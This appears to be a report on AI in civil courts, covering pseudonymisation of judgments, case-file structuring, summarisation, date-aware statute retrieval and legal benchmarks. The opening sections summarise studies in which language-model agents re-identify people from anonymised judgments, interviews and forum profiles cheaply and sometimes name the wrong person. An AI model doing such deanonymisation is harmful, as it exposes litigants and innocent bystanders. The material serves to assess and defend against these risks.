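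The 50 decisions contained 484 hidden items, and several students worked on each decision. They made 1,047 attempts to identify an item, of which 379 produced a confident answer. The researchers found enough evidence to check 294 of these answers and confirmed 262, a quarter of all attempts. Real initials were the weakest way to hide an item. Items hidden this way were almost four times as common among the confirmed successes as those the judge had called only "the claimant" or a similar role from the start, although the decisions contained about equal numbers of both. More than half of the confirmations rested on a detail that fitted only one answer, such as an athlete's fifth place at a particular tournament. An attack took 33 minutes on average and cost about €7.

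These results do not mean that a quarter of litigants are identifiable. The researchers chose decisions with a wide range of methods, and many of the hidden items were companies, cities or courts. Names of natural persons made up 37% of the items open to attack but only 24% of the confirmed successes. Evert reports a smaller experiment in which six people attacked ten local court judgments. They identified an insurance company from the format of its reference number and a city from its rent index, but no natural persons. Ordinary tenants and drivers leave fewer traces online than people whose cases reach the newspapers.

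Early tests of language models were also reassuring. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found in *Anonymity at Risk* that models could often identify people from anonymised Wikipedia pages but struggled to do so from Swiss court decisions. They judged the risk of re-identification minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases, and hoped this would encourage courts to publish more.

Language model agents can now search the web, compare what they find and search again. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, then gave the profiles to such agents. The agents identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person 25 times, at one to four dollars per profile. They also identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. The forum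 users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than most people.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examines how well removing names protects people from being identified. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people and tested 15 model configurations on them. The best identified almost half of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% without web search, using only the information retained in their parameters. Wen and Li then masked the named entities in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Masking had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the revealing information was in ordinary phrases about a job, a project or a period of time.

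None of these three experiments used civil court judgments, and the people in them had a larger online presence than a typical tenant. A better test for courts would use judgments, as *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) did with 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In that study, the attacker tries to restore the hidden words using general material, such as summaries and legal reports, or, as a worst case, the original judgments.

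The newer results still undermine the reassuring findings of 2023, mainly because of cost. At one to four dollars per judgment, attacking 10,000 judgments would cost between $10,000 and $40,000 and would not require recruiting law students. The cost also matters legally, because German and EU law treat information as anonymous if identifying the person would take an unreasonable effort in time, cost and labour. As that effort shrinks, a judgment that was anonymous when published may stop being anonymous, and the court cannot recall the copies.

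Attackers also make mistakes, which can hurt people unconnected to the case. In Evert's experiment, participants wrongly matched a judgment to press reports of a similar accident that happened exactly one month apart from the real one. When Wen and Li's models had the right name in their search results but did not choose it, they named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

### How much to remove

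Courts can use the same methods to decide what else to remove. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model to mark the phrases that had helped attackers. Removing the marked phrases changed 2.64% of the characters and reduced the average success rate on the 143 interviews from 75.1%, with no further protection, to 35.1%. Masking named entities reduced it to 62.0%. A court could run a model of this size on its own machines, but someone would first have to train and test it on judgments.

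Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, had a model rewrite the passages that risked identifying someone. They tested this on 53 real interviews whose speakers had been identified in earlier attacks. When an ordinary name-removal tool was used instead, attackers still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. When the passages were rewritten, attackers identified at most seven. The rewritten texts kept about 72–76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve.

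Losing a quarter of the information may be acceptable in a collection of interviews. If the lost quarter of the sheep judgment included the hole in the fence, readers would no longer understand why causation was in dispute. A court can invent a name for the farmer, but replacing facts such as those about the gate with plausible false ones would be worse than losing them, because lawyers would then cite a case that the court never decided.

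A workable rule is to remove any detail that the reasons do not depend on and to make the others less precise where possible. "On 14 March 2024" can become "in spring" unless a time limit is at issue. The judge can do much of this while writing, by referring to "the claimant" from the start and leaving out irrelevant details such as his former profession. This takes almost no extra effort and leaves fewer identifiers for the software to miss.

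Redaction also affects the value of judgments as training data, and providing such data is one of JANO's aims. A model trained on texts full of hyphens learns from sentences that no judge would write. Evert therefore prefers realistic invented names, which keep the text natural. Her method must still handle quasi-identifiers, for which good substitutes are much harder to find.

Courts could also publish a heavily redacted version for everyone and give some users a fuller one. A French report on Vie publique, a government website, proposes this for professional and commercial users who sign an agreement with the Cour de cassation on how they will reuse and pass on the decisions. Researchers and developers would get better material, and the court would know who has it. But courts publish decisions so that the public can check their work, and companies with an agreement could check it more thoroughly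 than ordinary citizens.

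## Structuring and summarising the case file

Pseudonymisation starts after the judge has finished, but much of the work she might want help with comes earlier. According to the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, a considerable part of the time spent on a case goes into sifting, ordering and preparing the material rather than applying the law.

A judge reads a file to find out what each party wants the court to order, which facts they disagree about, what evidence they offer on those facts, and the order of events. Pleadings rarely present this neatly. The defendant may respond on page 340 to a claim made on page 12, and the claimant may change his account in a later pleading without saying so.

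Under section 138 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the court treats a fact as admitted unless the other party disputes it. The judge generally takes evidence only on facts that are disputed and relevant, so if she wrongly believes the parties agree about the gate, she will not call the neighbour as a witness.

### The side-by-side table

German lawyers sort a file with a *Relationstabelle*, a table that sets out each party's account of the same point side by side. If the farmer had sued over his drowned sheep in Germany, it might look like this:

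| Point | Farmer | Walker | Status | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sheep drowned | Yes (complaint, p. 2) | No comment | Agreed | None needed |
| The gate | The walker left it open (complaint, p. 2) | He shut it (reply, p. 1) | Disputed | Neighbour's testimony |
| The way out | Through the gate (complaint, p. 3) | Through the hole in the fence (reply, p. 2) | Disputed | Photographs of the tracks and the hole |
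| The loss | €600 (complaint, p. 4) | He "has no knowledge of this" (reply, p. 3) | Disputed | Invoice |

Filling in the "status" column requires legal knowledge. The walker's silence about the drowning makes it an agreed fact. His remark about the €600 counts as a denial, because under German procedure a party may deny something by pleading ignorance of it if he neither did nor witnessed it. A tool that recorded the €600 as agreed because the remark sounds indifferent would relieve the farmer of having to prove it.

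To fill the table, a program first converts scanned pages into text and has the model list every factual statement with its document and page. The model then has to attribute each statement to a party. This is harder than checking who filed the document, because lawyers often repeat the other side's claims in order to deny them. For example, the walker's pleading contains the sentence "The claimant asserts that my client left the gate open", which reports the farmer's assertion.

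Next, the model matches statements about the same point, even if one lawyer writes "the hole" and the other "the defect in the northern boundary". It also classifies the reply as admitting, denying or ignoring the point. Finally, the program links each cell to its source page.

A party's silence about an alleged fact is the hardest response to establish. A retrieval tool that finds a denial on page 340 shows that the fact is disputed, but when it finds none, the parties may agree or the search may have missed the passage. The program therefore has to go through every pleading, not just the passages that best match a query, before it marks a fact as agreed.

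Mistakes accumulate here too, as they do with missed names. If extraction, attribution, alignment and linking were each right 95% of the time, independently, only about 81% of the entries would be right in all four respects. *JurisBench* (2026), a test of models on professional legal work, similarly found that even the best models did markedly worse when they had to complete a task from start to finish, because early errors affected later steps.

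### The German tools

Several German states are testing software for this work. The court presidents' survey gives the position in April 2026:

| Tool | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Codefy | Structures case files | Live across Bavaria since late 2024; tests or pilots in Berlin and Hamburg |
| Codefy II | Adds generative AI to Codefy | Individual practitioners in Bavaria are testing it |
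| MAKI | Structures, summarises and compares file contents in mass claims | Tests at the regional courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück |
| StruKI | Extracts and structures information from files | Two feasibility studies complete, project continuing |
| Logos | Builds the side-by-side table from the pleadings | Tests at the regional courts Munich I and Kiel |
| Robin | Displays the file in structured form, answers questions about it and builds the table | Prototype in testing in Rhineland-Palatinate |

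Codefy has by far the widest rollout for general file work, but the presidents note that Bavaria currently uses it without AI functions. Its adoption is evidence that judges find structured files useful, but it doesn't establish that language models structure them well. Software without AI can also save some labour. North Rhine-Westphalia's electronic file system, for instance, offers comparable functions, but users have to find, mark and sort the passages by hand, according to a statement published by the state parliament (Landtag NRW).

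Hesse finished a pilot of Codefy at the Darmstadt and Frankfurt regional courts and has no current plans to use it in live cases. The presidents do not explain why. After a proof of concept, Bavaria also dropped a tool that listed the parties' applications. CEPEJ complains more generally that developers of judicial AI often pursue technology for its own sake, so the results do not always meet users' needs. A published account of why Hesse stopped would help other states that are considering Codefy.

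One of the two StruKI studies, AKIRA, took place at the social court in Ulm. According to silicon.eu's *Digital Judge Assistants for the Baden-Württemberg Judiciary*, the project explored whether a language model could structure long case files, as groundwork for a broader assistant for judges. The other study took place at the Karlsruhe Regional Court.

MAKI has an easier task in one respect, because its developers know in advance which facts vary between mass claims. They can give each fact a field, and an empty field is easy to see. There is no such list of facts for a building dispute. The University of Göttingen is studying the legal and technical limits of the judge's assistant being tested in Lower Saxony, with €72,000 from the state over two years (idw's *Künstliche Intelligenz unterstützt Richterinnen und Richter in Zivilprozessen*). The project is meant to produce recommendations.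 The presidents' survey gives no accuracy figures for any tool in the table.

### The PRODIGIT evaluation

Better numbers come from Italy, though for tax judgments rather than case files. The PRODIGIT project, led by the governing council of the tax courts, summarises these judgments so that judges and lawyers can quickly see whether a precedent is relevant. *Legal Summarisation through LLMs* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2023) used about 1,500 decisions on registration tax, which is due on property sales and other recorded deeds.

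They compared two methods. Extractive summarisation copies the most important sentences unchanged, while abstractive summarisation writes a new text. Tax experts rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them. Twelve experts took part in a first round, after which the researchers dropped the extractive summaries. About 80 judges, lawyers and others took part in the second, each assessing three summaries of each of five decisions. The researchers received about 50 answers per system, with these average scores:

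| Criterion | IT5 (older, small model) | GPT-4, running text | GPT-4, issue by issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.11 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| Completeness | 2.15 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Correctness | 2.51 | 3.54 | 3.75 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.03 | 3.30 | 3.54 |

The issue-by-issue version lists each legal question with the principle the court applied. Dal Pont and colleagues prefer it, but the running text scored higher on all four criteria in the first round. The first-round averages for these summaries are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests about eight ratings per system, so the second round deserves more weight. Even there, the scores varied so much that probably only the difference in completeness is not due to chance.

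The correctness scores do not measure how often a summary contains a false statement, so a court that wants an error rate has to count false statements separately. In the first round, the extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the decision and so cannot contain anything invented, scored between 3.50 and 3.91 for correctness, below GPT-4's 4.25 for running text. They probably scored lower because the definition of correctness included capturing the key points and legal nuances of the decision.

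The project's ethics committee also excluded summaries written by people, partly because nobody could write them for every decision. The scores therefore don't show whether GPT-4 matched a competent clerk. Dal Pont and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch experiment that compared automatic summaries with ones written by people. Its evaluators found the human-written summaries more relevant and readable, and the automatic ones omitted important details.

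Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023 and would probably score higher. But a model that summarises judgments very well can still merge the two incompatible versions of the facts in a case file. It doesn't face this problem with a judgment, where the court has already decided which version to accept.

### Building timelines

Research on timelines has a similar gap. *LexTime* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 512 items about the order of events in US complaints. The models were up to 10.5% more accurate on these than on ordinary narratives. But a complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, so the test does not show how well models do when the defendant gives a different date.

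*LexChronos* (2026) uses one program to extract events from Indian Supreme Court judgments and another to score and refine the result. Each event has fields for its date, a description, the judge and the precedents cited. A trial court would need at least one more field, for the party who alleges the event. Without it, a disputed event looks as certain as the date of the complaint, and under the AI Act the chronology may count as interpreting events rather than ordering them.

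The German judicial language model project has its own benchmark, CaseArc (Wedel and Wais, 2026). It covers generating legal timelines from start to finish, which is closer to what a court needs than ordering pairs of events. TUM lists it as a short workshop paper, without results.

Deciding whether a deadline has been met requires more than putting events in the right order. *LexKairos* (2026) therefore tests separately whether models know statutory time rules, whether they can order events and calculate periods, and whether they can combine the two to decide if a claim is still valid. A court should also test these abilities separately, because a wrong answer about a deadline may come from a misread date or from the wrong rule.

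### Errors that matter in law

Some mistakes in a summary, such as a misspelt street name, are harmless. Others change what the judge has to decide, often without making the text any harder to read.

A summary can present a disputed fact as agreed by leaving out a phrase such as "according to the claimant", and the reader may have no other sign of the mistake. German judgments state agreed facts in the indicative and allegations in indirect speech, so a single verb form can determine whether a fact reads as agreed or disputed. The mistake is hard to undo once it reaches the judgment, because the factual part serves as evidence of what the parties argued orally. A court of appeal will normally treat the fact as agreed unless the party who disputes it has had the text corrected.

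A statement credited to the wrong party can look like an admission. If a summary wrongly reports that the walker "states that the gate was open", he seems to have conceded the farmer's main point. A contradiction elsewhere in the summary may reveal the mistake, unless the tool removes contradictions.

A lost date usually leaves a gap in the chronology or puts an event in the wrong place. Lawyers write "the following Monday" or "shortly after the inspection", and a program that cannot find a date may skip the event or use the date of the letter that describes it.

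A reader cannot tell from a summary that it has omitted a defence. Suppose a builder finishes a garage in Germany, and the customer accepts the work in June 2021 but withholds the last €18,000. The builder sues on 10 February 2025. The customer writes forty pages about cracks in the floor, then adds one sentence saying that the claim is in any event time-barred. The builder had three years from the end of 2021 to sue, so the deadline was 31 December 2024 and the customer is right.

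The model's summary describes the cracks in detail but omits the sentence in which the customer invokes the time limit. The judge appoints an expert, who finds the floor sound, and she orders the customer to pay €18,000. Had she seen the sentence, she would have dismissed the claim without appointing an expert. Even a perfect timeline would not have prevented this error, because under German law, as under French law, a court may apply the time limit only if the debtor invokes it.

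An omission can also hurt the builder. Suppose he replied that the two sides had negotiated over the cracks from September to November 2024. Negotiations suspend the limitation period, which would then have run until spring 2025, so his claim would be in time. A summary that included the limitation defence but left out the dates of the negotiations would cost him the €18,000.

Omissions like these can also breach the right to a hearing under article 103 of the Basic Law. A judge who reads the customer's defence and wrongly rejects it has made an ordinary legal mistake, but if she never learns of the defence because she relied on the summary, the court has denied him a hearing, even though he filed it properly and she acted in good faith. A court need not discuss every argument in its reasons, but failing to mention one that would decide the case strongly suggests that the judge overlooked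 it.

### Safeguards against these errors

Page links are the most common safeguard. They let the judge check who made a statement, whether the other party denied it and what date the document gives. They work only if she opens them, and they cannot reveal the missing defence, because a sentence the tool left out has no link. A developer can partly fix this by marking every passage in the pleadings that the summary doesn't cite. The customer's sentence about the time limit would then be easy to find, unless hundreds of passages were marked.

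Extraction prevents the model from inventing or rewording statements, but it was incomplete in the PRODIGIT tests, and a copied sentence can still mislead out of context. For example, if the sentence "The gate was open" is copied from a paragraph in which the walker repeats the farmer's allegation, the quotation is exact but credited to the wrong party. According to Dal Pont and colleagues, extraction works best on texts made of short sentences that each carry one message, but few pleadings are written that way.

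PRODIGIT combines the two methods. GPT-4 writes each legal principle in its own words and attaches up to three unaltered fragments of the judgment. An ordinary program can then check that every fragment appears in the judgment, but a person still has to decide whether it supports the principle.

Another approach uses a second model to check whether the statements in a summary follow from the source. This check misses omissions because it covers only what is in the summary. Dal Pont and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, LegalSumm, whose developers reported better scores on ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference text. Better ROUGE scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, since "the walker shut the gate" and "the walker never shut the gate" share almost all their words.

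The parties are better placed to find those, because each knows its own case and has a strong interest in seeing its defence on the list. Courts can therefore have the parties structure their own submissions. Mielke and Wolff describe the digital *Basisdokument*, a shared document conceived in 2021 and based on the idea of the side-by-side table. Four regional courts, in Hannover, Landshut, Osnabrück and Regensburg, tried it for eighteen months (Universität Regensburg). Lower Saxony's justice minister praised it for speeding up proceedings, though her statement gives no figures.

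A shared document requires lawyers to cooperate, and people without lawyers may find it difficult to use. The court can instead generate the table from ordinary pleadings and compare it with any summary the parties provide. It can also send the parties the table before the hearing and ask what is missing. This takes little work, and German judges already have to discuss the facts and the dispute with the parties. If the court decides a small claim without a hearing, it would have to give the parties time to answer in writing.

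## Finding the right provision and staying consistent with statute

Once the judge knows what the parties dispute, she needs the provision that governs it, in the version that applied at the time and with all its exceptions. A language model can often name the article from memory, but a court needs a tool that looks it up.

### From the code to a cited answer

A legal search tool starts by splitting the civil code into pieces. Section 535 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB), on leases, has two subsections. The first sets out the landlord's duties in three sentences, and the second obliges the tenant to pay the rent. The tool can index the section as a whole, by subsection or by sentence. It can also cut the text into passages of a fixed length, which often start or end in the middle of a sentence.

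The rest is standard retrieval-augmented generation. The program ranks the sections by how closely their pieces match the judge's question, and the model answers from the highest-ranked sections and cites them.

Prior, Milanova and Schultz (2026), in *Chunking German Legal Code*, compared 21 ways of splitting and indexing the BGB. They used 525 questions from laypeople, such as one about a woman who had left her flat, had trouble getting her deposit back after a change of landlord, and wanted to know how long she had to claim it. For each question, they measured the share of the correct sections that appeared among the program's ten highest-ranked sections. Indexing by subsection scored best, at 0.47, and whole sections came close, at 0.46. Fixed-length windows and a method that let a language model choose where to cut did worst.

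Computing the language model's cuts took 9 to 12 hours, while indexing whole sections took 51 seconds. One cut separated the rule in section 112 from its exception. The rule lets a minor with the necessary approvals run a business and make the contracts it needs, and the exception excludes transactions that require the family court's approval. In this test the program always returned whole sections, so the cut could only affect the ranking. A tool that passes on the pieces instead could give the model the rule without its exception.

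Even the best method missed more than half of the correct sections on average. Judges would probably get better results than these laypeople because they know the legal terms. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026), another study of German statutes, also concludes that such searches have difficulty matching everyday stories to statutory wording. A tool can reduce the problem by having the model restate the facts in legal terms before it searches.

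Prior and colleagues used a Google model to convert text into the numbers that the search compares. A court that keeps its data in-house would need a conversion model it can run itself, and would have to repeat the test with it.

### Rules scattered across a code

A code avoids repetition by stating a general rule once and referring to it elsewhere. Section 437 BGB lists what a buyer can do about defective goods, mostly by referring to other sections, including 323, 326 and 439 to 441. Other references are easy to miss. When a section mentions a "consumer", the definition in section 13 applies even if the section does not cite it.

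Special rules can also displace general ones. Article 1105 of the French *Code civil*, part of the 2016 contract law reform (*Ordonnance n° 2016-131 du 10 février 2016*, JORF, 2016), makes the general rules on contracts subject to the particular rules for each type of contract. A general rule on termination that a search returns may therefore be the wrong provision for a lease, even though its text matches the question well.

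In the case of the drowned sheep, a search for fault and damage should find article 1240. If the farmer waited six years to sue, the walker may rely on the five-year limit in article 2224. That article does not mention fault or damage, so the tool will find it only if someone asks about time limits or the system always checks for them.

One remedy is to follow the references automatically and add the provisions they point to to the model's input. Prior and colleagues expect this to help but did not test it. It also lengthens the input, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long one. A court could begin with the explicit references, which an ordinary program can extract. Experienced judges could then list the definitions, exceptions and time limits that apply to the most common claims.

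### Article 1382, article 1240 and the date filter

France renumbered its rule on fault liability on 1 October 2016. Old article 1382, as the Préfecture des Hautes-Alpes' *Extraits du Code Civil* reproduces it, has the same wording as today's article 1240. The reform also moved the rules on proof to articles 1353 to 1386-1, so the number 1382 now belongs to a different rule. A complete database of the code therefore contains three relevant entries:

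| Entry | In force | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Old article 1382 | 1804 to 30 September 2016 | Fault liability |
| Article 1240 | Since 1 October 2016 | Fault liability, in the same words |
| New article 1382 | Since 1 October 2016 | Presumptions, the inferences a judge may draw from known facts |

Suppose the sheep drowned on 14 March 2024 and the judge asks a model without a search tool for the legal basis. The model was trained on many judgments that cite article 1382 for fault, so it may answer that the walker must pay "under article 1382". The rule and the result are right, but a party who looks up that article will find a provision on presumptions.

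An ordinary search does not reliably correct this. Since old article 1382 and article 1240 have the same wording, the program may convert them into the same numbers and rank them equally. Before ranking the results, a date filter removes every version that was not in force on 14 March 2024, including old article 1382, so article 1240 comes first. New article 1382 remains, but it ranks low for a question about fault.

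Citing the wrong article number would probably not change who wins. *Le droit des obligations en tableaux* explains that the reform renumbered these articles but did not affect liability law. The reform did change contract law, so applying the wrong version there can change the outcome. *Question écrite n° 100444*, a question from the member of parliament Ollier to the justice minister, quotes Article 9 of the reform, which keeps contracts concluded before 1 October 2016 under the old law.

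Suppose the farmer signed a ten-year contract in March 2016 to buy hay at a fixed price. In 2022 the price of hay triples, and the seller asks the court to adjust the contract. Article 1195, which the reform introduced, allows a judge to revise or end a contract if an unforeseeable change of circumstances makes it excessively costly for a party who did not accept that risk. Under the old law, the Cour de cassation had refused such revisions since 1876. The seller may win if the filter is set to 2022, because the tool then finds article 1195, but he loses if it is set to March 2016, which removes the article.

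Which date to use is a legal question. For fault liability, it is normally the date of the harmful event, and for these contracts it is the date they were concluded. The contract rule has exceptions. The explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale lists three provisions that apply immediately to older contracts. One of them, article 1183, lets one party require the other to decide whether to challenge the contract, and a filter set to March 2016 would wrongly remove it.

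In 2018, parliament changed some of the new articles again. The law firm Soulier Avocats writes in *Réforme du droit des contrats* (2018) that substantive changes apply only to contracts concluded from 1 October 2018, while "interpretative" changes apply retroactively from 1 October 2016. A database that records only when each wording took effect would get the interpretative changes wrong. CMS, another firm, warns in *L'application dans le temps de la réforme du droit des contrats* that nobody can be sure the Cour de cassation will accept parliament's classification of the changes. Software cannot settle that question, so the tool should show the judge both versions of the article.

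Judgments need different treatment from statutes. If the filter removed every judgment from before October 2016, the judge would lose two centuries of case law on fault that is still useful. But the old rulings against revising contracts would mislead her about a contract from 2019. The database should record which version of a provision each judgment applied and whether the current version has the same content. This is easier when a French judgment cites both the old and new numbers, as in "article 1382, devenu 1240" (now 1240).

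### How often models apply the wrong version

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured such errors in German law. They had a language model compare versions of provisions from six statutes and write short cases whose answers depended on the version. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed the 697 results and accepted 312. In one case, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time capped his liability at €1 million, but the present cap of €1.5 million would let the company recover the full loss.

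For 115 questions, the law had changed after 1 November 2024, by which time the training data of the two models tested on them had ended. The other 197 required an older version of the law, and 84 of those also involved several provisions. The models answered from memory, with a web search, or with one of two retrieval systems that filtered by date. Both systems took the date from the question and had the model name the statute. The first then searched for provisions with similar text, while the second let the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

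The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome:

| Model and questions | Memory | Web search | Filter and text search | Filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, recent changes | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent changes | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2, one older provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
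| Claude Opus 4.5, one older provision | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, one older provision | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

The results from memory slightly understate what the models know. The researchers told the models to rely only on legal texts in the prompt and to refuse if the information was insufficient, but supplied no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about one older provision, which was arguably what the instructions required. GPT-5.1 is more worrying because it never refused a question about recent changes, and none of its answers from memory had fully correct reasoning.

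Web search helped some models, but they did much better on cases after October 2014 than on older ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of the law. The systems that filtered by date did not show this gap. Removing the date filter in a smaller test reduced accuracy substantially.

The models sometimes reached the right outcome without fully correct reasoning. With the filter and text search, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome in 87% of cases but reasoned fully correctly in only 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5, using the table of contents on questions about several older provisions, the corresponding figures were 79% and 37%. Prior and colleagues conclude that models are generally capable of the legal reasoning once they have the right text. Because courts must give reasons, these results seem to warrant a more cautious conclusion for them.

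Filtering was also easy because the program could take the relevant date straight from the question. A real file on the hay contract would contain dates for the signature, each delivery, the price rise and the lawsuit. A court's tool should therefore let the judge set the date, and it should display that date beside the answer.

All five models are weaker than the best available in December 2026. Newer models are trained on more recent law, but legislators will still change statutes after the training data end. DeepSeek v3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, gained the least from filtered retrieval. A court that plans to run an open-weight model on its own machines should repeat the test with that model.

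### Applying the provision to the facts

The German judicial language model project also tests subsumption. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, gave 12 models 596 exam-style cases. Each model had to name the provision, define its conditions, apply them to the facts and state the result. Another language model graded the answers on ten criteria, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. The table gives average scores and pass rates for some of the models:

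| | 581 published cases | 15 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 (83% passed) | 68.3 (93%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 (78%) | 66.6 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 (76%) | 69.3 (93%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight | 50.1 (45%) | 56.1 (67%) |
| Llama 4, open-weight | 36.1 (4%) | 37.8 (20%) |
| People without AI | Not tested | 50.0 (52%) |
| People with AI | Not tested | 65.7 (88%) |

The people were mostly law students with two hours per case, so the scores do not show that a model applies the law better than a judge. Exams also give the facts as settled, whereas a judge has to establish them, such as whether the gate was open. Small differences between models mean little, because when three people graded the same answer, their highest and lowest scores were 24 points apart on average. The gap between the strongest commercial models and the open-weight ones is harder to dismiss, because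 it was about 20 points on the new cases and 16 on the published ones, and the order of the models barely changed when five other language models did the grading.

Open-weight models often produced well-organised answers based on the wrong provisions, while the strongest models were more likely to write at length without applying the conditions closely to the facts. Nagl and colleagues gave the models no search tool. A good one might considerably reduce the use of wrong provisions, but it would do little about conditions being poorly applied, which the judge has to catch by reading. Stronger successors to the leading models have appeared since the test, and a court should repeat it with those too.

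The closest comparison from another civil law country is LEXam, which, according to Nagl and colleagues, contains 7,537 questions in German and English from 340 Swiss law exams. It uses language models to grade answers and checks their grading against human experts. Its reference answers can go out of date, since many questions are several years old. Courts that build their own tests should store the relevant date with every answer and review the answers when the law changes.

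Another line of research predicts what a court will decide. *AppeaLLM* (Wais, Prior and Chen, 2026), part of the same German project, addresses this task by imitating a "closed world", in which the available information is complete. Real cases are rarely like that, because a judge may learn at the hearing that the neighbour saw a different walker.

*A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026) points out that the Cour de cassation often rejects some grounds of appeal and accepts others in the same ruling, so a single label per case cannot record the outcome. Even from a correct prediction, the judge learns only what courts tend to do, and she cannot give that to the losing party as a reason.

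### Checking a cited provision

A judge can check each legal basis in an answer with five questions:

1. **Does the provision exist?** A program looks up the number in the official database. This catches an invented article 1240-7 but not article 1382, which still exists.
2. **Was it in force on the relevant date?** The judge sets the date, and the program finds the version that applied. Article 1382 passes again, because an article with that number was in force in March 2024.
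3. **Does the quotation match that version?** The program compares the two word for word. Article 1382 finally fails, because the quoted sentence on fault does not appear in the current text. Small differences matter here. Section 121 BGB requires a person to act *unverzüglich* (without undue delay), which is less strict than *sofort* (immediately).
4. **Does the answer address every condition?** The judge or a second tool lists the conditions and exceptions and looks for each in the answer. Under section 122 BGB, for example, a person who withdraws from a declaration made by mistake must compensate someone who relied on it, but not if that person should have known of the mistake.
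5. **Does the result follow?** The judge reads the reasons without the conclusion and asks what they support. In BenGER, models sometimes applied the law soundly and then stated the opposite result.

Ordinary software can handle the first three questions if it has dated versions of each statute. France's official legal website shows when each version took effect. Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of historical statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website. A German ministry that wants a reliable date filter may first have to build or license such a database, which would benefit every search tool in the courts.

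The last two questions require legal judgment, although a model can help by pointing out possible gaps. *AR-Bench* (2026) tests 14 models on similar work, using 8,700 annotated judgments. The models must detect whether a judgment contains a legal error, classify the error and write a correction. A court could build a smaller version of this test from judgments overturned on appeal for a legal mistake, adding some that were upheld to measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

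### Finding judgments that disagree

Two judges can carefully apply the same version of article 1240 and still disagree about whether leaving a gate open is a fault. If nobody notices, the outcome of similar cases may depend for years on which court hears them. Supreme courts exist partly to resolve such differences, but they first have to find them among thousands of judgments.

France's Cour de cassation plans to detect questions common to several cases. It has also worked with Inria, the national computer science institute, on software that suggests keywords for rulings and measures how similar two rulings are. Measuring similarity is only a first step towards finding a contradiction. A useful tool would collect judgments on the same provision, group those that answer the same legal question, compare the answers and send apparent conflicts to a judge.

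Comparing the judgments is the hardest step. Suppose two courts decide cases about open gates, and only one finds the walker at fault. The courts may disagree about the law, or the facts may differ because only one field had a sign asking people to shut the gate. In contract cases, one court may also have applied the law from before October 2016. Mixed rulings cause further mistakes, because two decisions labelled "partly successful" may have answered the disputed question in opposite ways. The tool should therefore compare the courts' answers to each question and show the judge the relevant passages side by side.

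Bulgaria can do more about a conflict once someone has found it, because its supreme courts can issue interpretative decisions that bind other courts. The country's drafting tool, which works from binding and selected decisions, may prevent disagreements, but it could also hide them. If every draft follows the selected decisions, judges who would have reasoned differently may never write the judgments that would reveal a problem.

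### Whether imitation freezes the law

Critics object that tools built on past judgments will make it harder for the law to change. French liability law changed in 1896, when the Cour de cassation held the owner of a tugboat liable for a fatal boiler explosion without proof of fault. The court relied on a phrase in article 1384 about things in a person's keeping, which courts had until then treated as little more than an introduction to the rules that followed. The legislature had not changed the text. A tool that imitated earlier judgments would have proposed dismissing the claim, and most judges of the time would have found its draft convincing.

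The effect could also reinforce itself. If judges sign drafts based on the majority view and the court publishes them, the next version of the tool will find even more judgments in favour of that view. A hundred decisions might then match because one model tends to draft them that way, not because a hundred judges considered the question and agreed.

Defenders can reply that judges followed settled case law long before computers, and that people in similar situations are entitled to similar treatment. A good search may help the law develop by finding a small court's well-reasoned minority judgment that nobody would otherwise have read. A judge who knows both lines of case law can also depart from the majority deliberately and explain why.

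This reply is convincing for a tool that shows disagreement, but much less so for one that drafts the majority solution. Courts can preserve some of the benefit by displaying the strongest judgments on each side, with their dates and the versions of the law they applied, rather than scoring how unusual the judge's view is. They can also mark which published judgments were first drafted by a language model, so that later tools do not count them as independent support.

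## Drafting decisions, from text modules to generated reasons

The more of a judgment a drafting tool writes, the more strongly it can steer that judgment. Some tools only insert a name and a sum into a standard form, while others draft the facts, the reasons and the operative part. A vendor may call either kind a "drafting assistant", so a court should decide how much text it wants from a tool before it compares products.

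### Four levels of drafting

| Level | What the software does | Cases it suits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Puts names, dates and calculated sums into a text that never changes | Payment orders, cost orders, attachment of wages | The case does not fit the form |
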